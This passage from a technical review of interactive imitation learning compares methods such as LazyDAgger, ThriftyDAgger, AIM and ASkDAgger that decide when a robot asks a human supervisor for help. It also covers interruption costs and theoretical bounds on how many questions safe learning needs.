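When a real robot arm moved a cup, people controlled 6% of the steps under this method, 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under EnsembleDAgger. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Each question counts as one step, however long the person takes to read and answer it, so the comparison probably understates the burden of a method that asks questions.

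Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) build on SafeDAgger's idea in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their system, R2-VLA, trains a network to predict how far the robot's action will be from the expert's, and asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold. They introduce a new way to choose that threshold. They test each of several candidates on complete tasks and count the failures. A candidate passes only if a system whose true failure rate equalled the user's limit would be very unlikely to fail so few times. Among the candidates that pass, they choose the one that asks for help least often.

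This test is strict. Suppose the user accepts a 20% failure rate and a 10% chance that the guarantee is wrong, and there are ten candidates with 100 trial runs each. By the binomial distribution, a candidate passes only if it fails at most 10 of its runs, even though 20 failures would match the accepted rate.

R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task set, and asked for help at 14% to 66% of decisions. The timing of the requests mattered. With one of the three robot models, R2-VLA succeeded in 72.0% of tasks on average, compared with 65.5% for a version that asked equally often but at random moments. A trigger based on the spread of the model's action probabilities reached 70.2% but asked more often.

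These guarantees are modest, since the targets for long tasks were only 35% to 40%. In the worst case, the expert supplied two thirds of the decisions and the robot still failed more than half the time. The expert was another trained policy, and the simulator could reset every trial to the same starting position. On a real robot, somebody would have to set up and supervise all the calibration runs. They would also have to repeat them with fresh tasks each time the system learned something new, because the guarantee would no longer hold.

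### Learning when the supervisor would step in

A person supervising a robot steps in when they think it is about to do something wrong, and stops worrying about manoeuvres it has mastered. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, try to reproduce this judgement. Their method, AIM, trains a network to output a number, Q(s, a), for a situation s and a proposed action a. The higher the number, the more likely the supervisor would be to intervene.

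An expert first watches two complete attempts and corrects them. For each situation in which the expert acted, AIM then has two actions to compare, the expert's (a_h) and the one the current policy would take (a_r). The expert's action gets the label −1, because nobody would step in to correct it. The policy's action gets the label +1 if its squared difference from the expert's exceeds a tolerance, ε (not the failure rate of the same name in conformal prediction), and otherwise gets no label. The network learns the labels by minimising this loss:

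J_AIM = average of [Q(s, a_h) + 1]² + average of f × [Q(s, a_r) − 1]²

Here f is 1 if the difference exceeds ε and 0 if it doesn't. This loss covers only situations in which the expert has acted, so AIM adds another that applies everywhere:

J_TD = average of [Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′)]²

Here s′ is the situation that follows s, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The term pulls the value of each situation towards that of the next one. High values therefore spread backwards from the point of trouble, so the system can ask for help before it makes a mistake. When Cai and colleagues removed this term, the success rate in their driving test fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

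The system asks for help when Q(s, a_r) exceeds a threshold, β. AIM sets β at the 95th percentile of Q over situations from the policy's own attempts, so it asks when an intervention seems more likely than in 95% of those situations. The expert then acts until the policy's action is within ε of the expert's.

Requests for help should decline because the labels change with the policy. As the policy learns, its actions come within ε of the expert's in more situations. In those situations, the +1 labels disappear and the −1 labels on nearly identical actions lower Q. An ensemble with a fixed threshold isn't tied to the expert's actions in this way, so it may keep asking for help in situations the policy has already mastered.

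That explanation is incomplete, because AIM keeps recomputing β. If every value of Q falls, the 95th percentile falls too, and 5% of the situations are still above it. Firouzkouhi and colleagues had this problem with their own percentile threshold. The rate of questions stayed roughly constant when they recalibrated it during training, so they now set it only once. AIM's requests did decline, probably for two other reasons. Its percentile includes situations from earlier, worse attempts, and a better policy seldom reaches those situations. Interventions also get shorter, since the policy comes within ε of the expert sooner.

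Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive, a simulator in which a car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic, and in MiniGrid, where a character finds its way through four rooms. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps that the expert had to watch or control. The trained policies then performed the task alone. The table gives their success rates and the expert's share of all training steps.

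| Method | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive expert share | MiniGrid success | MiniGrid expert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| The expert itself | 0.84 | – | 0.78 | – |

In MetaDrive, AIM came close to the expert's own success rate but used the expert about as much as ThriftyDAgger, the budget-based method. Its expert share was slightly higher (0.24 against 0.21), and its total was about 1,900 expert steps against 2,000. Its advantage there was that the policy learned more from each expert step. In MiniGrid, AIM also reduced the expert's work, using about 400 expert steps against ThriftyDAgger's 2,000.

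The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how one counts the time an expert spends watching. HG-DAgger's expert watches every step, so its 2,000 steps covered all of its training, and only about 900 were corrections. AIM could train for about 7,700 steps in MetaDrive because nobody watched most of them. The comparison is fair if watching a step takes as much effort as driving one. The count also leaves out context switches.

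All the supervisors in these experiments were neural networks. Cai and colleagues say AIM reduces the cognitive load on people, but they did not test it with people, which they list as a limitation. The simulated supervisor also made the problem easier. During the two watched attempts, it stepped in whenever the policy's action differed from its own by more than a set amount. AIM uses the same rule for its +1 labels, so the rule it had to predict was already part of its design. People time their interventions less consistently, and whether AIM could learn their timing is an open question.

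### Confident error

A system that is wrong and confident doesn't ask for help. In a MetaDrive example from Cai and colleagues, the car ahead suddenly turns right. The expert would have stepped in, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold. Networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that in some situations a language model never picked the right option, even when they phrased the question in 20 different ways.

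What the supervisor wants can also change while the scene looks the same. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), an expert taught a robot to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines, then switched to a zigzag. SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger did not ask for the extra help they needed, presumably because the whiteboard looked the same as before. The paper's own method, which adjusts its uncertainty based on the expert's latest corrections, asked for more help after the switch.

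More training doesn't reliably remove confident errors. Under system-gated supervision, corrections come only from situations in which the system asked for help. A mistake that doesn't prompt a request goes uncorrected, so it can persist through many rounds of training. Meanwhile, other errors disappear and the number of requests falls, which looks like progress. To find out how many mistakes the trigger misses, someone has to check a sample of the runs in which the system didn't ask.

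Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, showed six open vision-language models images of simulated robot failures and asked for the cause. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Some often answered "cannot be determined", but this apparent caution sometimes depended on the order of the options. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they checked, moving this option from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%.

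They recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead. In their scoring scheme, a correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one 11 in total, and a question to a person 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty for acting is 11 − 10p. The average for asking is 6 − 1.5p, because the simulated person answers correctly only 80% of the time. The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 0.59. At an accuracy of 40%, the penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting, while at 80% it is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. The models didn't follow this rule, and they asked just as often when the penalty for a question changed fourfold. Because measured accuracy is an average for a type of failure, a designer can use it to decide that a robot should ask about dropped objects, but not to identify which of the robot's confident diagnoses is wrong.

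A trigger can also work without measuring the policy's confidence, so it can fire even when the policy is entirely confident. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate how much of the task is complete from the video and the instruction. The system asks for help when the estimate drops sharply, as when the robot lets go of an object, or stops rising, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

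At its best settings, the trigger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on four simulated tasks, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag. The same settings worked on a real robot with a human supervisor, without adjustment for each task. But progress drops only after something has gone wrong, so the trigger can bring help in time to pick up a dropped block but cannot prevent a dropped glass from breaking.

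A system that combines several warning signals has to trade missed failures against false alarms. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the scene looks unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures. Raising the alarm when either sign appears catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but it also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. The paper recommends this more sensitive rule where a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment.

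## Limiting the number of handovers

Even a trigger that is always correct can call the supervisor too often. Each handover interrupts the person's work, and psychologists have measured the disruption this causes.

### What an interruption costs

Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes an experiment in which Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University interrupted people during a seven-step computer task. Even a five-second interruption slowed people's next step, because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* that this delay grows when the interruption is longer or more demanding, at least for interruptions of up to a minute. The burden formula gives every handover the same delay. Steering a robot is demanding, so merging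 several short interventions into one long one may save less than the formula predicts.

Interruptions can strain people without slowing their work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, mostly German students, play a personnel manager with a full inbox. They answered 12 emails without interruptions and 12 in each of two conditions in which their "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. The emails took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 or 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions themselves. The interrupted emails were slightly shorter but contained no more errors. On a 20-point scale, stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. Each condition lasted only about 20 minutes, so they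 can't say whether people would get used to the interruptions. A study that measures only how much other work a supervisor gets done could miss most of the harm.

Timing also matters. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious when they were interrupted in the middle of a task rather than at a natural break. A robot that is about to drop something can't wait for a break, so the methods below mainly reduce the number of interruptions.

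### LazyDAgger's two thresholds

SafeDAgger uses one prediction, and one threshold, both to call the supervisor and to hand control back. If the prediction hovers around the threshold, control goes back and forth. If it is wrong, the supervisor may lose control after a step or two, with the robot still in trouble. LazyDAgger changes how an intervention ends:

1. As in SafeDAgger, one network learns the task and a second learns to predict whether the policy's action will differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold, β_H.
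2. The policy acts until the second network predicts a difference above β_H. The system then calls the supervisor.
3. While the supervisor acts, the policy continues to propose actions but doesn't carry them out. The system now has both actions, so it can measure the difference instead of predicting it.
4. The system hands control back only when the measured difference is below a lower threshold, β_R.
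5. During the intervention, the computer adds random noise to each of the supervisor's actions before the robot carries it out, but records the original action as the correct one.
6. After each round, both networks train again on the enlarged data.

The noise pushes the robot slightly off the supervisor's path, so the supervisor has to show how to get back. The recordings then cover more of the situations the policy has difficulty with.

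The gap between the thresholds works like the one in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. Small fluctuations around 18 degrees don't turn the heating on and off repeatedly, because once it is on, it stays on until the temperature reaches 20. Similarly, a difference score that fluctuates around β_H causes one switch rather than many.

In this made-up example, β_H is 0.5 and β_R is 0.2. To keep it simple, the predicted and measured differences are equal, and the scores don't depend on who is in control. S means the system acts, and P means the person acts.

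| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One threshold | S | P | S | P | S | P | S | S | S | S |
| Two thresholds | S | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | S | S |

With one threshold, control switches six times and the person acts for three steps, while with two thresholds, control switches twice and the person acts for seven steps. The person still acts at step 8 because the system can't measure the difference until it has the person's action. If each switch takes L steps, the burden is 6L + 3 with one threshold and 2L + 7 with two. These are equal when L is 1, and the burden is lower with two thresholds for any longer delay. When L is 5, the burden is 33 with one threshold and 17 with two.

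Hoque and colleagues first tested LazyDAgger with simulated supervisors on three simulated robots that walk or run. Control switched 79%, 56% and 46% less often than under SafeDAgger, and the policies were at least as good. On the first robot, LazyDAgger's burden was lower however long a switch took. On the second and third, it was lower only if a switch took more than 4.3 and 7.6 steps. SafeDAgger used far fewer supervisor actions on the third robot, but its policy was worse, apparently because it received too little help.

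A person then supervised a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn any further, so the experiment tested help during the task rather than training. Without help, the robot failed all ten attempts. It succeeded in two of ten with SafeDAgger's rule, with 53 switches and 34 supervisor actions, and in eight of ten with LazyDAgger's, with 21 switches and 43 supervisor actions. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures happened because the robot reached the limit of 15 actions per attempt, often after interventions that had ended too soon. The other three, and both of LazyDAgger's, happened because the system did not hand control to the supervisor when it should have, which a better rule for ending interventions can't fix.

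In both the simulated and the real cloth experiments, β_R was equal to β_H, so the gap between the thresholds cannot explain this result. The test on the real robot also left out the noise, so LazyDAgger's advantage there probably came from step 3, measuring the difference instead of predicting it. The evidence for the gap's effect comes from the walking robots, where β_R was a half or a tenth of β_H. Even there, the results depended more on β_H than on β_R. Lowering β_R tended to improve the policy but also to increase the supervisor's work.

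Both thresholds need tuning by hand. Each new setting means running the experiment again, which takes up more of the supervisor's time.

### ThriftyDAgger's budget

ThriftyDAgger, from the same group, replaces this tuning with a budget. The supervisor chooses α_h, the share of time steps at which the system should request help, and the system works out the thresholds.

It also uses a different trigger, because neither disagreement with the supervisor nor unfamiliarity is a reliable sign of danger. A robot can have seen a narrow opening many times and still fail to get through it. ThriftyDAgger therefore measures two things:

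- Novelty is the variance of the actions that an ensemble of five policy networks proposes, as in EnsembleDAgger.
- Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the probability that the policy will finish the task after taking action a in situation s.

The network that estimates Q learns from attempts with known outcomes. Its target is 1 if the task is complete. Otherwise it is γ × Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there and γ is 0.9999. Estimates of success spread backwards from completed tasks. During training, the policy makes ten attempts without help after every 2,000 steps to keep these estimates up to date. These attempts take little effort in a simulator, but with a real robot somebody may have to reset the scene each time and clean up after failures.

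The system asks for help when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes control back when the measured difference between the two actions is small and risk is below a second, lower threshold.

The system sets its thresholds for asking for help from the budget. With α_h at 0.01, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its measure over all the situations the policy has visited. The threshold for handing control back is the median risk. If the 99th percentile of risk is 0.70 and the median is 0.20, the system calls the supervisor when risk exceeds 0.70 and keeps them until it falls below 0.20. It recalculates the thresholds after every attempt.

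The system can make up to about twice as many requests as the supervisor chose, because the 1% budget applies separately to each measure. In a test on the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues report rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. They also count 84 interventions in 10,000 steps, which is 0.84%, so the reported percentages presumably exclude some steps. The budget doesn't limit how long an intervention lasts. The table shows the supervisor's work over those 10,000 training steps and how often each policy then succeeded by itself.

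| Method | Interventions | Steps under human control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |

A person with a keyboard supervised a simulated robot and, with a budget of 1%, controlled it 42% of the time. ThriftyDAgger's policy was the best of the four, but it also had more than twice as many corrections to learn from as any other. The test therefore can't show how much of its advantage came from asking for help at better moments and how much from getting more help. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger placed more burden on the supervisor than LazyDAgger at any delay, and less than HG-DAgger only if the delay per intervention was longer than about 61 steps. However, the formula ignores the watching that HG-DAgger requires.

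Removing either measure lowered the success rate to 49%. On a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger reached 52%, compared with 56% for HG-DAgger and 40% for LazyDAgger.

Hoque and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using camera images. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and the HG-DAgger policy in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. A policy trained only on demonstrations never succeeded. The number of interventions was also similar, with 27 for ThriftyDAgger and 31 for HG-DAgger. When the robot could still get help after training, both policies succeeded every time.

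### The user study

The best evidence that ThriftyDAgger helps supervisors comes from the study of ten people supervising three simulated robots. The study's results for the older methods appear earlier in this report. The participants were seven men and three women aged 18 to 37, and some had no experience of robotics. Each used all four methods, in random order.

Under every method except HG-DAgger, participants also played the card game Concentration, looking for matching pairs among 24 face-down cards. When a chime sounded, they had to leave the game, switch screens and steer the robot from the keyboard. If several robots needed help, they dealt with them in turn before going back to the cards. Interruptions make the game harder because players have to remember where the cards are.

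| Method | Interventions | Corrective actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Seconds at the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – | 533 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with LazyDAgger, and participants found 58% more pairs. This time ThriftyDAgger required fewer corrective actions as well as fewer interventions than the other methods, so its burden was lower regardless of the delay.

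After trying all four methods, participants rated each for mental demand and frustration on a scale from 1 to 5. ThriftyDAgger's ratings were similar to LazyDAgger's, although participants achieved much more with it. Perhaps the difference between eight and ten interruptions in ten minutes is too small to notice, or ten participants rating from memory are too few to reveal it.

The study compares complete systems, so it is hard to tell how much the budget contributed. ThriftyDAgger also had a different trigger, and Hoque and colleagues did not adjust the other methods to make the same number of requests. A fairer test of the budget would keep the trigger the same and vary only α_h, which they left for future work.

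### What a budget cannot do

A budget for help requests is set before anyone knows how often the system will need help. Suppose the budget allows 100 requests. If the robot gets into trouble 500 times, even a perfect trigger leaves 400 cases without help, a miss rate of 80%. If the robot gets into trouble only 20 times and the system uses its whole budget, at least 80 of the requests are false alarms.

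ThriftyDAgger's percentiles can cause both problems because, like AIM's, they only rank situations against each other. As the policy improves, the threshold can fall, and the system requests help at risk levels that previously didn't trigger a request. In a simplified driving test by Cai and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger still asked for help along a whole row of obstacles after 2,000 training steps, including in situations it had often encountered before.

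A budget that is too small is worse for safety, because the threshold rises and the system acts alone in situations where it is likely to fail. It also gets no corrections there, so the policy may not improve where it most needs to. LazyDAgger has no budget, but its experiments show a similar effect. When Hoque and colleagues raised β_H too far, the system asked for help too rarely and the policies got worse.

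The ThriftyDAgger paper suggests varying the budget, allowing fewer requests at night, when operators are less available, and more during training than afterwards. This fits the supervisor's schedule better, but a robot can still need help at night.

### Targets for errors instead of requests

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) criticises ThriftyDAgger's fixed rate because it doesn't depend on how well the robot performs. In ASkDAgger, the user chooses one of three targets. The first is sensitivity, the share of the robot's wrong plans that lead to a request (1 minus the miss rate). The second is specificity, the share of its correct plans that don't lead to a request (1 minus the false alarm rate). The third is a minimum success rate for the robot and supervisor together.

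When the system asks for help, it also shows what it was about to do, such as where it would grasp an object. The supervisor approves the plan or demonstrates a better one. From each answer, the system learns whether its plan was right at that level of uncertainty. It uses these answers to estimate how the chance of failure rises with uncertainty, and to estimate the likely outcomes of the plans it didn't ask about. It then picks the threshold that meets the target.

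To detect confident mistakes, the system also asks at random, with a fixed probability p. These random questions catch some of the errors that the threshold misses:

total sensitivity = threshold's sensitivity + p × (1 − threshold's sensitivity)

In the tests on simulated tabletop tasks, the target was 0.9 and p was 0.2. The threshold therefore had to catch 87.5% of the wrong plans, and random questions caught a fifth of the remaining 12.5%.

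Luijkx and colleagues tested the thresholds most thoroughly on recognising handwritten digits, where a program supplied the answers. The system tracked nine levels of sensitivity and nine of specificity. With a success target, it queried the program often at first, then less and less, until the model exceeded the target without help. On the tabletop tasks, the method kept to its sensitivity target and did at least as well as ThriftyDAgger with fewer demonstrations. Part of the reduction in demonstrations came from using approved plans as training examples, so the result doesn't show that the thresholds alone were better.

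Random questions also set a minimum rate of interruption. With p at 0.2, the system asks about at least one decision in five, even after it has mastered the task. This may be tolerable for occasional choices such as where to grasp, the kind the method is for, but not for a robot that chooses ten actions a second.

A budget limits the demands on the supervisor's time but lets the number of errors vary. An error target limits errors, but a weak policy could then keep its supervisor busy all day. A machine can follow both only if it can stop and wait when they conflict.

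Other recent methods estimate whether help would be useful. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that use websites. It estimates from past results whether the teacher could solve the current problem, and asks for help only if that seems likely. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that explore tunnels while a person suggests routes. The system learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after help. Training rewarded requests that led to progress and penalised both those that didn't and unanswered requests that proved unnecessary.

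In a study with people and a real robot, this system sent fewer alerts than a fixed rule that called for help whenever the robot stopped moving or exploring. The robot also explored more effectively, and participants had a lower workload. But the training reward has no separate penalty for interrupting the supervisor. Any help that leads to progress earns at least 6 points, while a step of progress without help earns 1. The system can learn to avoid useless requests, but the reward does little to discourage requests that help only slightly and interrupt something important.

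## How few requests are enough to learn safely

Designers can use a budget or an error target to control how often a system asks for help, but they can't tell from either one how many answers the system needs in order to learn. Theorists prove bounds on this number, which are limits that hold for every task meeting certain assumptions. The bounds are encouraging when the system can recover from its mistakes, but much less so when a single mistake can't be repaired.

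### How errors grow with the length of a task

Suppose a policy has learned only from demonstrations and picks a wrong action in a share ε of the situations the expert gets into. In a task of H steps, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere is at most H × ε. Once it has strayed from the demonstrated situations, it may get every remaining step wrong, and there can be nearly H of those. If each wrong step costs 1, this gives the classical bound:

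extra cost compared with the expert ≤ H² × ε

Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks the cost really does grow this fast. DAgger also collects the expert's answers in situations that the policy gets into by itself. If the policy errs in a share ε of those situations, the bound becomes:

extra cost ≤ u × H × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε at 0.001 and u at 3, a task of 100 steps has a bound of 10 for pure imitation and 0.3 for DAgger. For 500 steps the bounds are 250 and 1.5, so making the task five times longer multiplies the pure imitation bound by 25 and the DAgger bound by 5.

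The improvement depends on u being small, as it is when a car drifts towards the edge of its lane and an expert can bring it back within a few steps. But no expert can undo a robot dropping a glass, so u may then be as large as H, and DAgger's bound is no better. Using the same ε for both methods also favours DAgger, because the situations a policy reaches are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to learn. The guarantee requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to u × H, with the expert labelling every step.

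Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that pure imitation can do better than the classical bound. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did, and they analyse whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 1% of attempts. Each new demonstration then has a 1% chance of exposing it, so few such candidates survive several hundred demonstrations. The survivors depart from the expert in only a small share of attempts, however long an attempt is, and each departure costs at most H. Leaving out constants:

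extra cost ≤ H × log(number of candidate policies) / number of demonstrations

With 1,000 candidates and 700 demonstrations, the policy departs from the expert in about 1% of attempts. Even without corrections, the loss now grows in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues prove that corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions.

Their result also requires that the expert's own policy be among the candidates, that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, and that the policy use the same network at every step. If each step needs its own rule, the bound goes back to growing with the square of the length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in that case, being able to question the expert doesn't help in the worst case. When mistakes are recoverable, however, DAgger's bound is again proportional to u × H, as *How To Guide Your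 Learner* (2023) explains.

Learning also takes more demonstrations when the expert is inconsistent, as human supervisors are. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists lower bounds under which halving the permitted gap between policy and expert doubles the number of demonstrations needed from a consistent expert but quadruples the number needed from an inconsistent one.

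Compounding errors may also matter less in practice than the classical bound suggests. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines how many actions a robot should carry out before it looks again. Compounding errors greatly affected the best number only with the smallest data set, 100 demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, three rounds of partly automated HG-DAgger changed that number only modestly. Foster and colleagues still think that corrections probably help in practice and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

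### The price of a single answer

Foster and colleagues count whole attempts, but a supervisor can also answer a question about one moment. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyses a version of DAgger that works this way. The policy makes an attempt, the computer picks one moment from it at random, the expert supplies the right action, and the policy updates immediately. The bound is u × H × log(number of candidate policies) / number of answers.

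This beats demonstrations if giving an answer takes much less effort than demonstrating R/u steps, where R is the highest total reward for an attempt. If R is 1,000 and u is 5, the two break even when an answer takes about as much effort as demonstrating 200 steps.

In simulation the advantage was much smaller. On several of four movement tasks, the method matched or beat pure imitation with half as many labels, all of which came from a trained network. Under the burden formula, an answer that interrupts the supervisor with a delay of 15 steps adds 16 steps of burden, so halving the number of answers wouldn't come close to offsetting the interruptions. The supervisor could answer many questions in one sitting, but then the policy couldn't learn from each answer before choosing the next question, which is the source of much of the theoretical advantage.

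### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A learner can need far fewer answers if it chooses its questions. Suppose a robot has to learn the distance at which its supervisor would brake, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres, to the nearest centimetre. If it asks whether the supervisor would brake at 5 metres, then at 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range, it needs about 10 answers. With randomly chosen examples it would need on the order of 1,000. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) gives the general result that, to reach an error rate of ε, a learner that chooses its questions often needs a number of answers proportional to log(1/ε), while one that doesn't needs a number proportional to 1/ε. This assumes that the supervisor's rule is simple and among those the learner considers, and that the supervisor never errs.

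*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) drops the last of these assumptions. Its learner keeps track of every model of the expert that fits the answers so far. It asks the expert only when its top two actions are so close that another of these models could reverse their order. Unlike earlier attempts to make DAgger ask less, this method has a proven limit on the number of questions. The limit depends on the margin, the difference between the probabilities that the expert recommends the best and the second-best action. If the margin never falls below some value m, the limit is proportional to 1/m² and hardly depends on how long the learner runs. Halving m therefore means the expert may have to answer four times as many questions.

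The ceiling also grows with the complexity of the models, which is roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all earlier situations can still be wrong about a new one. For simple linear models, this is about the number of parameters. For flexible models, it can be so large that the ceiling is of little use. Sekhari and colleagues also construct a case in which a learner that asks fewer than √T questions in T rounds makes at least √T more mistakes than the expert. The length of the task can matter even more. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a bound for learners that estimate the long-run value of actions grows with the cube of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies the permitted number of questions by eight.

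For imitation learning, Sekhari and colleagues require a clear margin only in situations a good policy would reach. They reason that human drivers are confident in familiar traffic but not necessarily in an emergency that a learner has caused. They also show that a learner may need to ask questions when the expert is noisy. In one constructed task with H steps, a learner with only recorded demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them, or over a million for 20 steps. In a simulated pole-balancing task, their method performed as well as learners that always asked, while asking far fewer questions.

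*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a more cautious rule. Suppose one plausible model of the supervisor gives braking a probability of 0.9 and steering 0.1, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The learner uses the lower probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.1, and asks the supervisor with the remaining probability of 0.3. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

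### When a mistake can be irreparable

Most of these bounds add up mistakes, so a learner can make up for an early disaster by performing well for long enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that allow no such recovery. They call the supervisor a mentor. In each of T rounds:

1. The learner observes an input, which describes the situation in n numbers.
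2. It chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees and takes the mentor's action.
3. The round has a payoff between 0 and 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet.

The learner learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe has happened, but not how likely it was.

The payoffs multiply, since the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the chances in each round. With a payoff of 0.9999 every time, the learner has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000. The measure of success is regret:

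regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the learner's payoffs

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the learner does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret for the whole run and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question to approach zero as T grows.

The learner needs a way to apply old answers to new inputs. The paper assumes that reusing the mentor's action from a similar input lowers the payoff by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two inputs. Suppose the mentor approved an action when an object was 30 centimetres away, and it is now 31 centimetres away. If L is 0.002 per centimetre, reusing the action lowers the payoff by at most 0.002.

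### Why this is impossible in general

Even so, no general method meets both goals. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose question rate approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a separate coin toss can decide which. The wrong action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the assumption about similar inputs holds. But an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

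With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, the learner can ask about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, which account for 90% of rounds, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but together they leave the learner about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one. The construction works whenever the sections far outnumber the questions and the rounds far outnumber the sections. A learner can avoid this outcome only if the share of rounds in which it asks doesn't shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

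This is a worst case, and a real mentor's decisions are rarely a series of unrelated coin tosses.

### How a learnable mentor changes the result

Both goals become possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension and for the inputs not to be too concentrated in one place. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class's policies can produce every possible combination of answers. The coin-toss class fails this test because it can produce every combination across all its sections, and the number of sections grows with T. The class of mentors who always brake below some fixed distance passes because each answer narrows down that distance. If the class meets the stricter requirement of a finite Littlestone dimension, the inputs can come in any sequence.

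The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and chooses among them according to the weights. In randomly selected rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that were wrong.
- Before acting, it looks for a similar input for which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks.

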